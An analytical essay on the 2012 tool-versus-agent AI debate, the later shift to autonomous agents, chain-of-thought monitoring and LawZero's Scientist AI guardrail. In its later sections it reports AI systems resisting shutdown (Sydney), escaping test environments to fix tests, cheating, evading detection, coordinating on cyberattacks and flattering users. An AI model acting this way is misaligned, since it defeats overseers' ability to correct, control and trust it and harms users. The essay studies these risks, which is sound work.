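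Karnofsky thought that only line 3, the prediction function, had to do something that neither people nor computers could already do. He pictured it as the human method of prediction, run on better hardware with more data than any person could read. Computers had overtaken people at arithmetic almost overnight, without rewriting their own code, because people understood the procedure and machines could run it faster. An AGI might therefore arrive suddenly and still be a tool.

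Karnofsky asked Tallinn which function worried him, and Tallinn chose the prediction function. Tallinn later compared it to a rug with all the potential problems swept under it, because he thought a function that can predict anything is already an AGI. He suggested asking designers what their system would do with a hard question, such as whether P equals NP, an open problem in computer science. Some powerful part of the system would be working towards an answer, he argued, and it might know more physics than its makers. He asked what would guarantee that this work had no harmful side effects.

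Karnofsky answered that predicting is just calculating. People imagine the results of an action without performing it, so a computer should be able to do the same. He was right about the lines he had written, but Tallinn was worried about the function that was still missing, and neither of them could know how it would work.

Tallinn also pointed out that the tool could easily be turned into an agent. Someone could write a short "master program" that repeatedly queried the tool for the best next step and carried it out. In his example, the master program queries the tool for which data to send over the Internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that a master program would probably, though not definitely, make the tool a powerful agent. He had said earlier that connecting Google Maps to a car's controls was neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person, a claim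 that looks weak now that there are driverless taxis.

They agreed that the tool could be terrible in the wrong hands. Karnofsky called it "an enormously dangerous entity" because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He thought the first unscrupulous person to switch one on might quickly develop superweapons and take over the world. He considered it safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks and balances. Karnofsky called tools safer because they were less likely to cause a disaster their users did not intend, though they might do nothing to prevent one that somebody wanted.

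At the end of the exchange, Tallinn summarised Karnofsky's view as a probability of at least 99% that, barring some other disaster, the first AGI would be a tool of this kind, have no side effects, and not be used to make another kind of AGI. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but might be close enough for now. Tallinn gave this scenario a probability of less than 10%, and probably less than 1%.

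For three independent claims to be 99% likely together, each has to be about 99.7% likely. That is far too much confidence for claims about a technology nobody had built. Karnofsky was more cautious in his essay a year later. He still pictured AGI working as a tool by default, but he gave no probability for this.

### What the program leaves out

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky first addressed the instruction to go through all possible actions. No computer could do this for real-world plans, and Google Maps doesn't check every route either. With 10 options at each of 50 steps, there are 10^50 possible plans.

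Yudkowsky said that if he were designing Google Maps, he would start with a standard method called A-star. It adds the length of each partial route to an estimate of the distance left, such as the straight-line distance to the destination, and always extends the route with the lowest total. If the estimate is never too high, A-star finds the shortest route. A faster version multiplies the estimate by a number w greater than 1, and its route can then be up to w times as long as the shortest one. If w is 1.5 and the shortest route is 100 km, the program may return any route of up to 150 km, depending on the details of the search.

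This hardly matters for a driver, but an AGI's plan for something in the real world would be far from perfect. It would depend both on what the user asked for and on which plans the search method happened to find easily. The user controls only the request, and the search method might favour plans with some feature that nobody asked for or notices.

Yudkowsky used Rubik's Cube to argue that the planner would also have to be more than a fast human brain. Anyone can work out what a given series of turns will do to a cube, but it took about 30 years of mathematics and programming to produce an algorithm that solves any position in at most 20 moves. The researchers succeeded by understanding the structure of the problem and writing a program that solves cubes in a way the unaided human mind can't. To do better than humanity on such problems, an AGI would have to do original research and write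 its own code. One commenter added that such a system seems much riskier than a chess program with a fixed search method.

He concluded that Karnofsky's program had four "magical" components. He meant this as a technical term for parts whose workings nobody has explained:

| Component | What it has to do | Why it is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the user | Turn a request into a rule for scoring outcomes | People leave most of what they care about unsaid |
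| World model | Predict the results of actions | It has to cover every subject, including human behaviour |
| Planner | Find good plans without checking them all | The search method affects which plan comes out |
| Explainer | Show the plan so that a person can judge it | The real reasons may be too long or too strange to follow |

The explainer is the most important of these for Karnofsky's argument, because a tool's safety depends on people rejecting bad plans. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends moving a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AGI recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to check for themselves how the protein will fold.

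Yudkowsky expected users to tire of taking such answers on faith and to demand plans they could understand. The designers would then have to make the program predict how each possible explanation would change the user's beliefs, and choose an explanation on that basis. Karnofsky had imagined the report as a simple display, like a route on a map. In Yudkowsky's version, the program has to run a second search to produce the report, and choosing words for their effect on the reader is already quite close to acting.

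### Accurate advice that does harm

Yudkowsky illustrated this with an example from a reader called Viliam_Bur. The original version appears in the LessWrong comment thread *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*. A sick person asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that there is none, that the patient will die soon, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The prediction was correct and the disease is gone at no cost, though the program only answered a question.

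A designer can try to prevent this by changing the program's goal, but Yudkowsky thought each obvious change would cause a new problem. A program that aims for good outcomes rather than accurate beliefs may tell the user a falsehood that will lead them to the right action. A program that aims to make the user happy may try to persuade them to take drugs.

One person in the thread replied that this program was still an agent. They argued that a real tool would choose its answer first and then present it by a separate method, so it would never pick words because they made the answer come true. Someone would have to program the harmful behaviour deliberately. Another reader thought the report was wrong by its own standard, since the patient got rid of the disease. The reply was that the program had been looking for an easy, technically correct answer, and that designers who believed a machine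 was safe as long as it only gave answers might well settle for that.

The point about separate methods is good, but it may not be enough. A participant in the thread on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* noticed that the prediction function could predict either what happens if people carry out an action or what happens if the computer outputs that action as its answer. In the second case, the answer's effect on its readers counts towards the score, so the program will favour answers that influence people in useful ways, even if it displays them with an ordinary interface.

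If designers limit the tool to predictions that ignore its own influence, some will be wrong, because people will act differently after reading its reports. Designers would therefore have to choose between accuracy and safety, and Karnofsky's six lines don't settle that choice.

### Does software usually ask first?

Karnofsky had told Tallinn that pretty much all software so far gave people predictions and suggestions and left the decisions to them. In reply, Yudkowsky suggested looking for counterexamples. Computers reallocate memory, cars change their fuel mix and correct skids, and trading programs buy and sell in microseconds, all without a person's approval. People notice the software they interact with, but it is a small part of what runs. Designers involve a person when the person's advice is worth the cost and delay, and Yudkowsky thought it usually wasn't.

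These examples refute the claim that software normally works as a tool, but not the claim that it could. An engineer could make a stability control system that only displayed a suggestion, but the car would crash before the driver finished reading it. Karnofsky was right that programmers can often separate calculating from acting, but as Yudkowsky argued, they often have good reasons not to. This makes a safety plan that depends on everyone choosing tools less likely to work.

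Yudkowsky also defended SI against the charge of negligence. He argued that many people had a solution to the dangers of AI that seemed obvious to them, but hardly any had proposed AI that only advises. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wanted to merge humans with machines, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted machines that valued a certain kind of complexity. The leading AI textbook's three and a half pages on AI risk didn't mention tool AI.

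One commenter objected that two well-known figures in AI, Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, did consider tool AI the most likely approach. Yudkowsky's defence is still reasonable, since a small charity can't answer every proposal in advance. But it only excuses SI for not discussing tool AI, and isn't evidence that tool AI is a bad idea.

He cared more about the point that a tool would need the same specialists as an agent. Either kind of system needs a model of the world, and its designers have to make sure it can find the user in that model and work out what the user wants. He compared the claim that experts on Friendly AI could help only with agents to saying that someone who optimises sales for an orange company could not do it for a banana company. For a system that was never going to modify itself, he would want almost the same team, with fewer people experienced in the mathematics of self-reference.

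Yudkowsky thought such people should also decide whether a tool was the right choice. They would have to know exactly how much safer a plan is when it goes through a human, and he admitted he had made little progress in describing this himself.

This is a good argument for having specialists in AI safety but a weaker one for giving money to SI, because a donor could accept all of it and still think SI had the wrong people or was working on the wrong problems.

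### Printing AIXI's plan instead of running it

Karnofsky replied in the comments. He thought the debate lacked precision, so he restated his proposal in terms of AIXI, which Yudkowsky had mentioned as a rare example of an AGI design clear enough to analyse. AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, and no real computer could run it exactly. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under that weighting. According to Yudkowsky, after talking to people from SI, Hutter came to agree that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its reward button.

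Karnofsky asked his readers to suppose that somebody had found an efficient approximation of AIXI. He would then use it in four steps:

1. Write a program that calculates AIXI's best policy and prints it in readable form. The program can also answer questions about what the policy would do, but it contains no code for carrying it out.
2. Run the program and examine the policy. If it looks destructive, change the program, for instance by altering what it tries to maximise, until the policy looks safe and desirable.
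3. Carry out the policy by some other means than an AIXI agent.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the policies are reliably good, and only then automate more of the process.

He claimed this would be better than developing a theory of Friendliness before any working AGI existed, because people could learn from experiments. Yudkowsky didn't see the comment at the time, and apologised for missing it when he eventually answered.

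Yudkowsky thought the proposal failed at the first step. The programs inside AIXI predict only what it will observe next, as a string of ones and zeros. One program might represent the world as atoms, another as quantum fields and another in some way that no human would recognise. The designers therefore can't look up what a policy would do to people. They also can't give AIXI a goal such as curing cancer, because its formula scores only what AIXI observes, and AIXI might get the high-scoring observations by tampering with its sensors.

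Yudkowsky considered this problem unsolved even in a toy world such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Some patterns in it, called gliders, move across the grid. He said nobody knew how to specify an AI that would try to make as many gliders as possible, rather than make itself see gliders, unless they told it in advance what its world was made of. He said this was true even if the AI had unlimited computing power.

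The readable printout was also a problem, because producing it requires some understanding of human values, which Karnofsky had hoped to do without. When people ask about the effects of a plan, they mean the effects they care about. Yudkowsky imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which would destroy her music collection. A program with no information about the value of music might omit this difference, and a program that listed every physical effect would never finish. Users could ask questions, but only about dangers they had already thought of.

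One commenter disagreed and thought AIXI was easier to inspect than Yudkowsky suggested. People could study a sample of the programs it used, which would be hard to read but not designed to be incomprehensible. They could also look at the future observations AIXI expected. If it had been given all of Wikipedia, for example, it could predict what later versions would contain, and people could learn a great deal about the effects of a policy by reading them.

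In a comment that begins *Can you be a bit more specific in your interpretation of AIXI*, another reader asked how a tool version of AIXI would differ from the original. If the tool version treated its printout as an action that affects the world, it seemed to be an agent that acted through words. Otherwise, it was unclear what it would count as an action when comparing plans.

### Google Maps or the Netflix Prize

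Karnofsky answered that he was not recommending AIXI and had chosen it only because it was precise. He accepted that both problems sounded very hard in the abstract, but thought ordinary programmers had solved them repeatedly. Google Maps has limited data and does not process information the way he does, and he couldn't make sense of a printout of its calculations. It still makes good predictions about real roads and shows them on a map he understands. He asked why this should stop working with AGI.

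Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was far less complex than a human brain. He suggested looking at the Netflix Prize, a $1 million competition for the best program to predict how people would rate films. The winning entry combined many algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to find out why it recommended a particular film. He said the same of neural networks and most other AI methods. Karnofsky guessed that the people who worked on the winning entry had good interfaces for understanding its recommendations and had used them to improve it. He said he might look into this, though not as a high priority.

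Neither of them offered evidence about what the winning team could see. But the team could measure its success without understanding the program, by comparing the predicted ratings with real ones. This method works well when the worst result of a mistake is a bad film recommendation. If a plan could kill a lot of people, its users need to find any mistake before they try the plan, so they need a better explanation than Netflix did.

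Yudkowsky also distrusted this kind of argument, which he called "reference class tennis" because each player picks a favourite group of past events and insists that AI will belong to it. The economist Robin Hanson compared AI to the farming and industrial revolutions, Kurzweil compared it to technologies that improve at a steady exponential rate, and Karnofsky compared it to software that gives advice. Yudkowsky preferred to take a particular design and ask what it would do. One reader replied that this was just another way of winning the game, since it put AI in a special class where past evidence didn't count.

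Nobody had a working design for an AGI in 2012, so past software was some of the only evidence available, and Karnofsky reasonably started from it. But Google Maps works on one well-understood kind of problem, and its human designers decided in advance what users would need to see. An AGI would have to work out for itself what to show people in any subject, and Google Maps gives little evidence about whether it could.

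In his last comment in the exchange, Karnofsky asked for detailed examples of software for which the tool approach had failed and developers had needed to prove safety in advance. Another reader suggested cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation software. These examples show that programmers work very differently when a mistake would be disastrous, but they are not quite what Karnofsky asked for. The reader did not show that anyone had tried the tool approach and failed, and developers of such software still test its parts as they go.

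### Two assumptions that neither side could test

By the end, each side had conceded a good deal. Karnofsky accepted that a tool would be dangerous in the wrong hands, that it might be able to improve itself, and that AGI might require a substantially different approach from normal software. Yudkowsky accepted that a tool might turn out to be the best design, and that one part of the Friendliness problem would disappear if the tool never modified itself. He thought building a superhuman planner whose reasoning people could follow would be hard but not unthinkable. He hoped to keep parts of his own Friendly AI understandable to its programmers, and guessed that doing so might cause 30% of the total trouble.

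The remaining disagreement was about two empirical assumptions. One was that developers can make very powerful systems transparent. Karnofsky's argument depended on this because human approval adds very little safety if the person can't tell a good plan from a catastrophic one. Partial transparency might be enough when people can test the AI's advice on a small scale. A doctor can test a new drug on a few volunteers without understanding how the AI invented it, but nobody can run a small trial of a plan to reorganise the world economy.

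The other assumption was that tools are no harder to build than agents. Karnofsky thought ordinary software development naturally produced tools, and he added in the comments that developing software this way was also faster. Yudkowsky disagreed, endorsing a reader's summary of his reply that included the claim that a superintelligent tool would be harder to build than an agent because its developers would have to prevent it from repeatedly improving itself.

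A participant in the thread on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* argued that Karnofsky didn't need to show that tools are easier to build than agents, since tools would deserve attention simply for being much safer. That justifies criticising SI for neglecting tools, but safer tools are not enough to make the world safe. If agents are easier to build or more useful, a less careful team may build one while the careful team is still checking its tool's advice.

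## What has AI since 2012 shown about tools and agents?

Developers first built something close to Karnofsky's tool and then turned it into an agent. The large language models of the early 2020s could answer questions on almost any subject, but only when a user prompted them. By 2026, AI companies were selling models that browse the web, write and run programs, and carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. Karnofsky's critics had predicted this shift to agents better than he had.

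### Why a tool might become an agent

The best-known argument that this would happen is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, which quotes Karnofsky at length and disagrees with him. Part of the argument is economic. A tool has to wait for a person to read its answer and act on it, and this wait takes up a larger share of the total time as the tool gets faster.

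By Amdahl's law, if human review takes a fraction h of the time a process needs, speeding up the rest can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a stock-trading decision, so a better algorithm can at most double the speed. Suppose an AI needs 50 minutes to write a program and a person needs 10 minutes to check it. If a new model writes the program in 5 minutes, the whole job takes 15 minutes instead of 60, and checking takes up two-thirds of it. To go much faster, a company would then have to cut the checking.

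Gwern also doubted that human checking would stay useful. In "advanced chess", people play with a computer's help. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By the early 2000s the program did most of the work and the players picked from its suggestions. From about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided the games, some as trivial as a misclick. Karnofsky had expected teams of people and computers to be powerful in every field, but in chess the human's choice of moves helped for only about ten years.

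The same pressure exists wherever people want a result rather than advice. Gwern pointed out that drivers who ask Google Maps for directions really want to be at their destination without having driven. YouTube used to predict which video a user would watch next, and later moved to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and a reward signal strengthens the ones that work. Gwern accepted that laws and the fear of rare disasters might slow the move to agents, but did not expect the pressure to go away.

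The rest of the argument is about intelligence. Gwern offered a "trivial proof" that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it performs as well as a tool when actions are useless and better when they help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and it doesn't address safety.

Much of Gwern's evidence concerns choices a program makes while it learns or calculates. Researchers who check a trial's results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the sample a fixed trial would need. Similarly, a neural network can learn more efficiently by choosing which examples to train on, and can answer better by concentrating on the relevant parts of a question.

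This is true, but it uses the word "action" very broadly. Google Maps also selects which routes to examine first, and Karnofsky never objected to that. His tool could make any number of choices inside its own calculation as long as it only reported the result. The better evidence against him comes from cases where an AI learns by doing something outside itself, such as running an experiment or running a program to see if it works. Karnofsky would have allowed a short list of safe actions, but that list would have to become very long for a tool to keep up with an agent.

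Gwern's more damaging point is that so many drivers follow Google Maps' directions that the directions change the traffic. People in Los Angeles and elsewhere have accused navigation apps of making traffic worse. Even Karnofsky's favourite example of a tool therefore affects the traffic it predicts.

### Many services instead of one mind

The strongest restatement of the tool view came from Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected that researchers kept picturing a superintelligence as a single mind with goals, an idea they had taken from idealised models of human decision-makers. He suggested instead picturing a large collection of AI services, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. Each would do a bounded job, such as translating documents, designing circuits or developing new services, and together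 they could do whatever people expected of an AGI.

Drexler could accept that agents would be useful. In his model, people build agents as one product among many, and the system that produces them is not itself an agent. AI research is also a set of tasks that services can speed up, so progress doesn't depend on one program that rewrites itself. His model avoids the weakest part of Karnofsky's proposal, which is that a person has to approve everything. Much of the safety comes from the limits on each job. For example, a translation service that keeps no memory between documents and can't send messages has few ways to cause a catastrophe.

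Some of this has happened, since companies connect their models to search engines, databases and other models. But customers have preferred one model that does almost everything over a large set of narrow services. The same model can translate a document, write a program and manage a long project. Whoever deploys it therefore has to set the limits on its job, and a user who wants a long job done has reasons to loosen them.

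### Who was ahead in 2023?

In April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (West, 2023) asked readers of the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, who had been right. The evidence then favoured Karnofsky about as much as it ever has.

One participant thought both sides had been fairly wrong. AI had become much more general than the tool camp would have predicted, yet it was "extremely non-agentic". The participant would have expected so much general ability to require agency. After rereading Karnofsky's essay, the participant thought its main argument was that AI need not be an agent, and that this had held up so far.

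Another participant thought AI was heading by default towards the kind of agent that MIRI had worried about, and promised to admit to having been very wrong if the leading systems in five years' time were still basically autocomplete and could not take a long series of actions without a human in the loop, unless this was because people had agreed to slow down. The five years run until 2028, but the leading systems already take long series of actions.

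Others doubted that the models were as passive as they looked, because they had learned to predict what people write, and people have goals. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, had tried to persuade users to prevent its shutdown. Gwern had considered the worry that a tool might develop dangerous aims while planning mostly theoretical, until GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, proved so good at imitating agents.

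When the same question appeared on LessWrong, a commenter raised a point against MIRI. Its staff had used the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom floods the room after he tells it to fill a cauldron, to show how hard it is to give an AI even a simple goal. By 2023, people could ask a chatbot for all sorts of things and usually get a sensible response. Understanding the user was one of the four components Yudkowsky had called magical in 2012, and developers achieved much of it by training models to predict large amounts of text. The commenter still took seriously the risk that an AI might seek power or deceive people.

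By 2023, it was easy to make a crude agent out of a language model. A short program can give the model a goal, prompt it for the next step, carry out that step and feed the result back to the model. Tallinn had described such a "master program" in 2011, and Karnofsky had agreed that it would probably turn a tool into an agent. One participant in West's thread observed that people on the Internet had built these programs quickly without waiting for an AI company to do it.

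### From answering to acting

These early agents often got stuck, partly because the models inside them had learned mainly to continue text. Developers then trained models to act by giving them tasks with checkable results, such as repairing a program until it passed its tests, letting them try many sequences of actions, and reinforcing the ones that succeeded. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a group led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, described the leading companies as focused on building "generalist AI agents" that could plan and act across almost every human task.

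In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares explained that companies build agents because agents make business sense and users want them. They also argued that engineers can't get a docile tool just by wishing for one, because training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. Their examples included OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

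Reinforcement learning makes it harder to turn an agent into a tool than it was in the six-line program Karnofsky sent to Tallinn, where changing "execute" to "report" in the last line was enough. A company can do something similar by making its model ask permission before each command, but this doesn't undo the training. Rewards for getting things done have shaped how the model calculates, so it may already tend to choose actions that got results, which could include ways of getting a person to say yes.

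No single figure measures how often people still approve each step an agent takes, but the trend is clearly away from such approval. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before their release, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The study reports that companies increasingly deploy their most capable systems as agents, which carry out long tasks with growing autonomy. It also reports that another language model now commonly reviews an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, so that the system can block a harmful action in time.

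Agents have also done things nobody asked them to do. In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described incidents from the previous few months in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. Some worked together towards goals nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks. Taylor and colleagues wrote that one recent incident happened during the institute's own testing.

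In 2012 Karnofsky thought it was common sense not to let a computer act in the world until people were very sure it would be helpful. Companies have instead let agents act while still finding out how the agents behave.

### Can people see why a model does what it does?

Karnofsky's proposal also depended on people understanding what a powerful system recommended and why. For a while this looked more achievable than Yudkowsky had suggested. Many recent models work through a hard problem in a "chain of thought", a passage of ordinary language written before the answer. This is probably the closest anyone has come to the readable printout that Karnofsky wanted. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called it a unique opportunity, because a monitor can read the passage for signs that the model intends to misbehave. But they warned that this monitoring misses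 some misbehaviour, and that developers could easily lose this view of the model's reasoning through their own design decisions.

By December 2026, monitoring in general was getting harder. In tests of new models before their release, Taylor and colleagues tracked the properties that make it possible to catch an agent doing something undesirable. They found that many were weakening, some faster than expected. The institute had already warned in May that what AI oversight depends on was likely to weaken unless someone intervened.

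Another way to check on a model is interpretability research, which studies the activity inside its neural network. Researchers can now identify what many of a network's internal parts respond to. That is progress, but it isn't enough for a user to work out why the model chose one plan over another, or whether it left out something important.

Models can also detect some changes to their own internal activity. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues at LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded, disturbed a model's activity at one sentence of a text and then asked it which sentence it was. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, identified the sentence easily and often perfectly. One of the disturbances resembled dropout, a technique sometimes used in training, so the researchers discussed whether a model could recognise that it was in training. If it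 could, its good behaviour during training would be weaker evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

Yudkowsky's comparison with the Netflix Prize has held up better than Karnofsky's with Google Maps, because developers can measure how well a language model performs much more easily than they can find out why it gave a particular answer.

### Scientist AI

The later proposal closest to Karnofsky's tool is Bengio's "Scientist AI", which LawZero is trying to build. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described an AI that explains the world from observations and does not pursue goals in it. They wanted to use it to help human scientists and to study how to build a safe superintelligence. They also wanted it to serve as a guardrail on other AIs, estimating the harm a proposed action might do and blocking the action if the risk was too high.

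The guardrail is the biggest difference from the 2012 proposal. Karnofsky put a person between the calculation and the action, and Gwern argued that the person would be too slow. Bengio instead puts a tool there, which could check actions at machine speed. He thus accepts that other people will build agents.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design in detail. Its main part is the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. It works in three stages:

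1. **Labelling the data.** Software turns every source into either a fact, such as a measurement or a mathematical proof, or a record that somebody said something. If an old advertisement calls smoking harmless, the data will contain the fact that the advertiser said so. The truth of the claim stays open.
2. **Training.** The Predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement y is true in a context x, given all the data D. A part called the Explainer proposes possible explanations for what people said. One of these must always be that the claim is true.
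3. **Checking the answer.** Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the risk of harm with and without it. If the answer adds too much risk, the system returns "noprediction".

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps will produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates that the steps have a 55% chance of working, and that telling the user so has a 30% chance of causing harm. The system compares this risk with the risk of staying silent in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the risk of harm from staying silent were 1%, answering would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, from 1:99 to 3:7, and so raise the log-odds by about 3.7. The system withholds the answer if its designers have set the limit on this increase below 3.7.

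The labels are meant to stop the Predictor from imitating people. An ordinary language model learns to continue what people write, including their lies and threats. The Predictor should learn that people lie, but should not learn to lie itself. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compared the Predictor to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

The designers also forbid any training that rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose a World Cup match and then plays badly for Brazil to make the prediction come true. Bengio's group is trying to avoid the kind of choice between accuracy and safety that Karnofsky's program left to its designers. The Predictor can forecast the effects of its answers when somebody asks, but those effects never count towards its score in training.

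From these rules and some further assumptions, the group proved an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Among possible Predictors that score about equally well in training, some share are dangerous before training favours any of them. R is the largest such share at any score, and C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

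Bengio and colleagues argue separately that R and C should be small, since the formula doesn't show this. They expect R to be small because a major catastrophe would require many wrong answers that all fit together, which random errors would rarely produce. They expect C to be small because the training never rewards errors that fit together this way. Their case for safety is much more precise than anything Karnofsky wrote about tools. It also somewhat resembles what he distrusted in SI's plan, because it is a proof whose main assumptions nobody has tested on a full system.

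No full system exists yet. The 2026 paper gives requirements for the software that labels the data but no finished algorithm, and LawZero's published research consists of papers on the design and experiments with existing models. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and Canada and Germany have since committed up to $300 million, as Fortin (2026) reported in *ALL IN 2026*.

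Bengio's group admits that the safety argument leaves a lot out. People could misuse honest predictions, the data might not contain enough information to reveal a hazard, and somebody could build the Predictor into an agent, as with Tallinn's master program. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that would also need independent verification and operational controls.

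A more serious worry is that the Predictor may not be capable enough. The ban on rewarding outcomes rules out the kind of training that made recent agents so useful. If Gwern is right that AI learns better by acting, the guardrail will have learned less than the agents it has to check. Judging a plan is often easier than inventing one, but this helps the guardrail less if the agent has designed the plan to look harmless. The group expects the Predictor to handle unfamiliar subjects well because it learns causes rather than phrases, but says experiments still have to confirm this.

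For the guardrail to work, companies such as OpenAI and Google would also have to deploy it, as BGR's *LawZero Will Be An 'Honest' AI That Protects You From Rogue Agents* points out. It would have to block agents often enough to protect customers, but not so often that it annoys them.

### Possible, safer and chosen

Karnofsky was right that a general tool was possible, at least at the level of capability AI had reached by 2023. GPT-4 could discuss law, medicine and programming, and it took no action unless somebody connected it to other software. SI's claim that an AGI would probably have a utility function and act to maximise it describes such a system poorly. Nobody has yet shown that a tool can be far more intelligent than people.

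Karnofsky was partly right that a tool would be safer. A model that can only answer questions can't launch a cyberattack by itself, but it can still do harm by what it tells people, as Yudkowsky argued with his example of the despairing patient. Bengio's group gives sycophancy as a real case. Chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear, which can encourage vulnerable people in dangerous beliefs or plans. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to manipulate its users, but developers reward models for answers that people like, and this can teach a model to flatter.

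Karnofsky had expected AGI to work as a tool by default, and he was wrong about what developers would choose. People still disagree about what counts as an AGI, but developers turned their most general tools into agents within about two years. They didn't have to be unusually reckless to do so, because customers wanted the work done and a company that offered only advice would have lost them to a rival. Only a law or an agreement between the companies could have kept them all building tools, and neither existed.

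## Was the Singularity Institute worth funding, in 2012 and later?

Karnofsky could be wrong about which kind of AI developers would build and still be right that SI was a bad choice for donations. In a long part of his 2012 essay, he set aside his arguments about AI and assessed whether SI's staff were good enough for the job they had taken on.

GiveWell rarely judged people in this way. If a charity hands out bed nets, an evaluator can check whether bed nets have worked before and doesn't need to know much about the director. SI wasn't repeating anything that had worked before, so Karnofsky thought he had to weigh the general competence of its staff. He expected some readers to find this mean-spirited, but he used only information SI had made public, and he believed SI's people would rather hear the whole truth than be spared hurt feelings.

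### Arguments, endorsements and tests

One of SI's main aims was to warn people about AI, so Karnofsky thought it should at least argue well. He had read a very large part of what it had published and found no clear answer to any of his three objections. Muehlhauser partly agreed. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, he quoted a writer who had tried to fill the gaps in Yudkowsky's side of a debate with Robin Hanson and "still ended up with very little", and said he knew the feeling. He blamed a lack of time, money and people, and said that even Nick Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence would cover only a small part of what researchers had worked out in conversation. This may have been true, but donors couldn't assess arguments that SI had never written down.

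In his February 2011 interview with SI, Karnofsky had said that many impressive people spoke at the Singularity Summit but few explicitly endorsed SI's mission or its ability to carry it out. According to his notes, SI named Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as its two biggest endorsers. Tallinn had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of SI's ideas, found none and became a donor.

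By 2012 people were citing Thiel and Ray Kurzweil to Karnofsky as supporters of SI. He had watched both men speak at the Summit and thought they disagreed with SI. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which is hard to reconcile with expecting AGI to be catastrophic by default. Kurzweil seemed to think safety came from transparency and strong institutions rather than from a theory of Friendliness. Karnofsky suspected they supported SI because they liked the conference or ambitious technology. He said a clear public statement from them in favour of SI's arguments would change his view somewhat.

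He was probably right about both men, but he left out of this part of the essay Tallinn, who plainly did accept SI's argument. Muehlhauser conceded the general point and said SI hadn't tried very hard to get endorsements. He was more impressed that the leading AI textbook discussed work by Yudkowsky and other researchers associated with SI.

Karnofsky also wanted SI to test itself by achieving something impressive, which he defined in the interview as something many people have tried to do and few have managed, such as patents, publications and commercial products. SI had some publications, but they were in philosophy, and he doubted their relevance. SI's representatives explained that the institute had often changed direction. For example, Yudkowsky had been creating a programming language called Flare, which might have impressed people, until he decided it was the wrong problem. They also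 feared that useful AI products would help others build an unfriendly AGI.

Karnofsky suggested that SI could develop something harmless, such as speech recognition or translation software. Google researchers later developed the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, while working on machine translation, so SI's caution made some sense. But outsiders can't tell whether a group is hiding dangerous insights or has none.

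SI did have one plan for showing what it could do. Michael Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of recognised experts to make sense of research on popular but confusing subjects such as diet. By May 2012, SI had also published a strategic plan and monthly updates, which Karnofsky welcomed. But the only goals he saw for measuring SI's progress were either basic, such as designing a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers.

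Muehlhauser answered that commercial products would mostly distract SI from its mission, and that a 30-year forecast can't provide quick feedback. He admitted that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute worked on similar questions and had published many more peer-reviewed papers and won some major awards. That rather supports Karnofsky, since it shows people could study the distant future and still produce work outsiders respected.

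### Rationality, activities and the theft

SI's supporters often implied that they were more rational than other people, and the institute was setting up a separate group to teach rationality. When Karnofsky asked for evidence that they were more rational, people pointed him to Yudkowsky's Sequences. He had enjoyed them and disagreed with very little in them, but he compared them to good essays about basketball, which would not prove that the author could play. He would have been more impressed by successful businesses, prestigious awards, clear innovations, or wealth and power.

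He thought this belief did practical harm. When outsiders rejected its arguments, SI seemed to conclude that they were less rational, instead of sharpening or reconsidering the arguments. The belief might also lead SI to hire only people who already agreed with it and to trust its untested theories too much.

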